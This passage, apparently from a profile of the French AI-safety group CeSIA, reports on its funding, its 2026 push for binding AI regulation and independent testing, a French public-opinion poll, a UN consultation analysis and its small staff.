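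CeSIA had set out seven levels of success for the plan, and these meetings rank near the bottom. The lowest level required only that the team document its work and gain insights. The sixth was a G7 statement or UN resolution that mentioned red lines, and the seventh was a resolution to start negotiations. CeSIA reported no such G7 statement in its July newsletter, which came out after the planned summit.

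The proposal had raised nothing on Manifund with nine days left. But on 9 December Longview Philanthropy had recommended a grant to CeSIA of $2 million over two years, which works out to about three times CeSIA's 2024 budget each year. CeSIA said it had not yet received any of the money. The hiring that followed in May is consistent with the grant having arrived but doesn't prove it.

### CeSIA and Berthet in 2026

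CeSIA explained its current aims in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, its hiring post from May 2026. Over the next 18 months, it wants to help replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones: precise risk thresholds, evaluation that does not depend on the companies' goodwill, disclosure required by law, and international coordination. The title compares AI companies to banks before the financial crisis, which used their own statistical models to decide how much capital they needed. Supervisors could inspect the banks' books but could not compel them to change.

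The July newsletter made the same argument using aircraft as an example. European rules require any failure that could destroy a large airliner to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in test flights. The analogy is good support for independent testing of AI models but weaker support for a numerical limit, because engineers have long experience of how aircraft fail, and nobody can yet calculate nearly as precisely how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

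On 9 July, CeSIA, six other European organisations, and researchers including Bengio wrote to the president of the European Commission, urging her to enforce the AI Act. From 2 August, the Commission would have the power to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

CeSIA has also tried to show that the public is on its side. It commissioned a poll from OpinionWay and published the results in May in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it greatly or pause it. The other half were in neither group.

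A later analysis covered 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance, 73% of which mentioned safety. CeSIA introduced it by asking what the world wants from AI governance, but the submissions can't really show that, because the people and organisations who write to such consultations aren't representative of the world.

CeSIA is still small. Segerie put the team at seven people in early 2026, compared with eight employees in late 2024. It would grow to about ten if the May recruitment filled all three posts and nobody left. CeSIA may not have filled them quickly, since the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Head of Policy Analysis* notice had a new deadline of 30 September, four months after the first. The advertised salaries for the three posts total €150,000 to €193,000 a year, not far below what the founders had budgeted for their whole staff in 2024.

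Berthet was still chief operating officer in December 2025, the latest date for which a source gives his title. He was still at CeSIA in May 2026, answering applicants' questions.
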